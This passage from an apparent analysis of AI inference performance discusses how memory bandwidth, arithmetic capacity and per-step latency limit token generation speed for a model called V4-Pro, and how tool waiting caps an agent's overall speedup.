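Doubling both memory inputs gives almost all the gain that more memory can provide, because arithmetic then becomes the limit. For this workload, that gain would be about twofold. Larger gains would require more arithmetic capacity as well, or a model that needs less arithmetic per token.

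Extra memory bandwidth hardly speeds up a single agent on a large rack. Epoch AI fitted a delay of 5 milliseconds per step to benchmark runs, and with that delay V4-Pro writes about 190 tokens per second for one user. Doubling the bandwidth would raise this by 2%. Reducing the delay to 0.27 milliseconds, the value that Davies and colleagues' assumptions imply, would raise it about 11-fold, to 2,100.

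This is the largest jump in any of these examples, and it doesn't depend on memory factories. Much of the 5 milliseconds comes from software and uneven loads, which engineers can improve on machines already in use. The remaining delay depends on the links themselves, and latency has improved slowly for decades. Faster writing may also speed up an agent's work by a smaller factor. If the agent spends half its time waiting for tools such as compilers and websites, writing 11 times as fast would let it finish only 1.8 times as fast.
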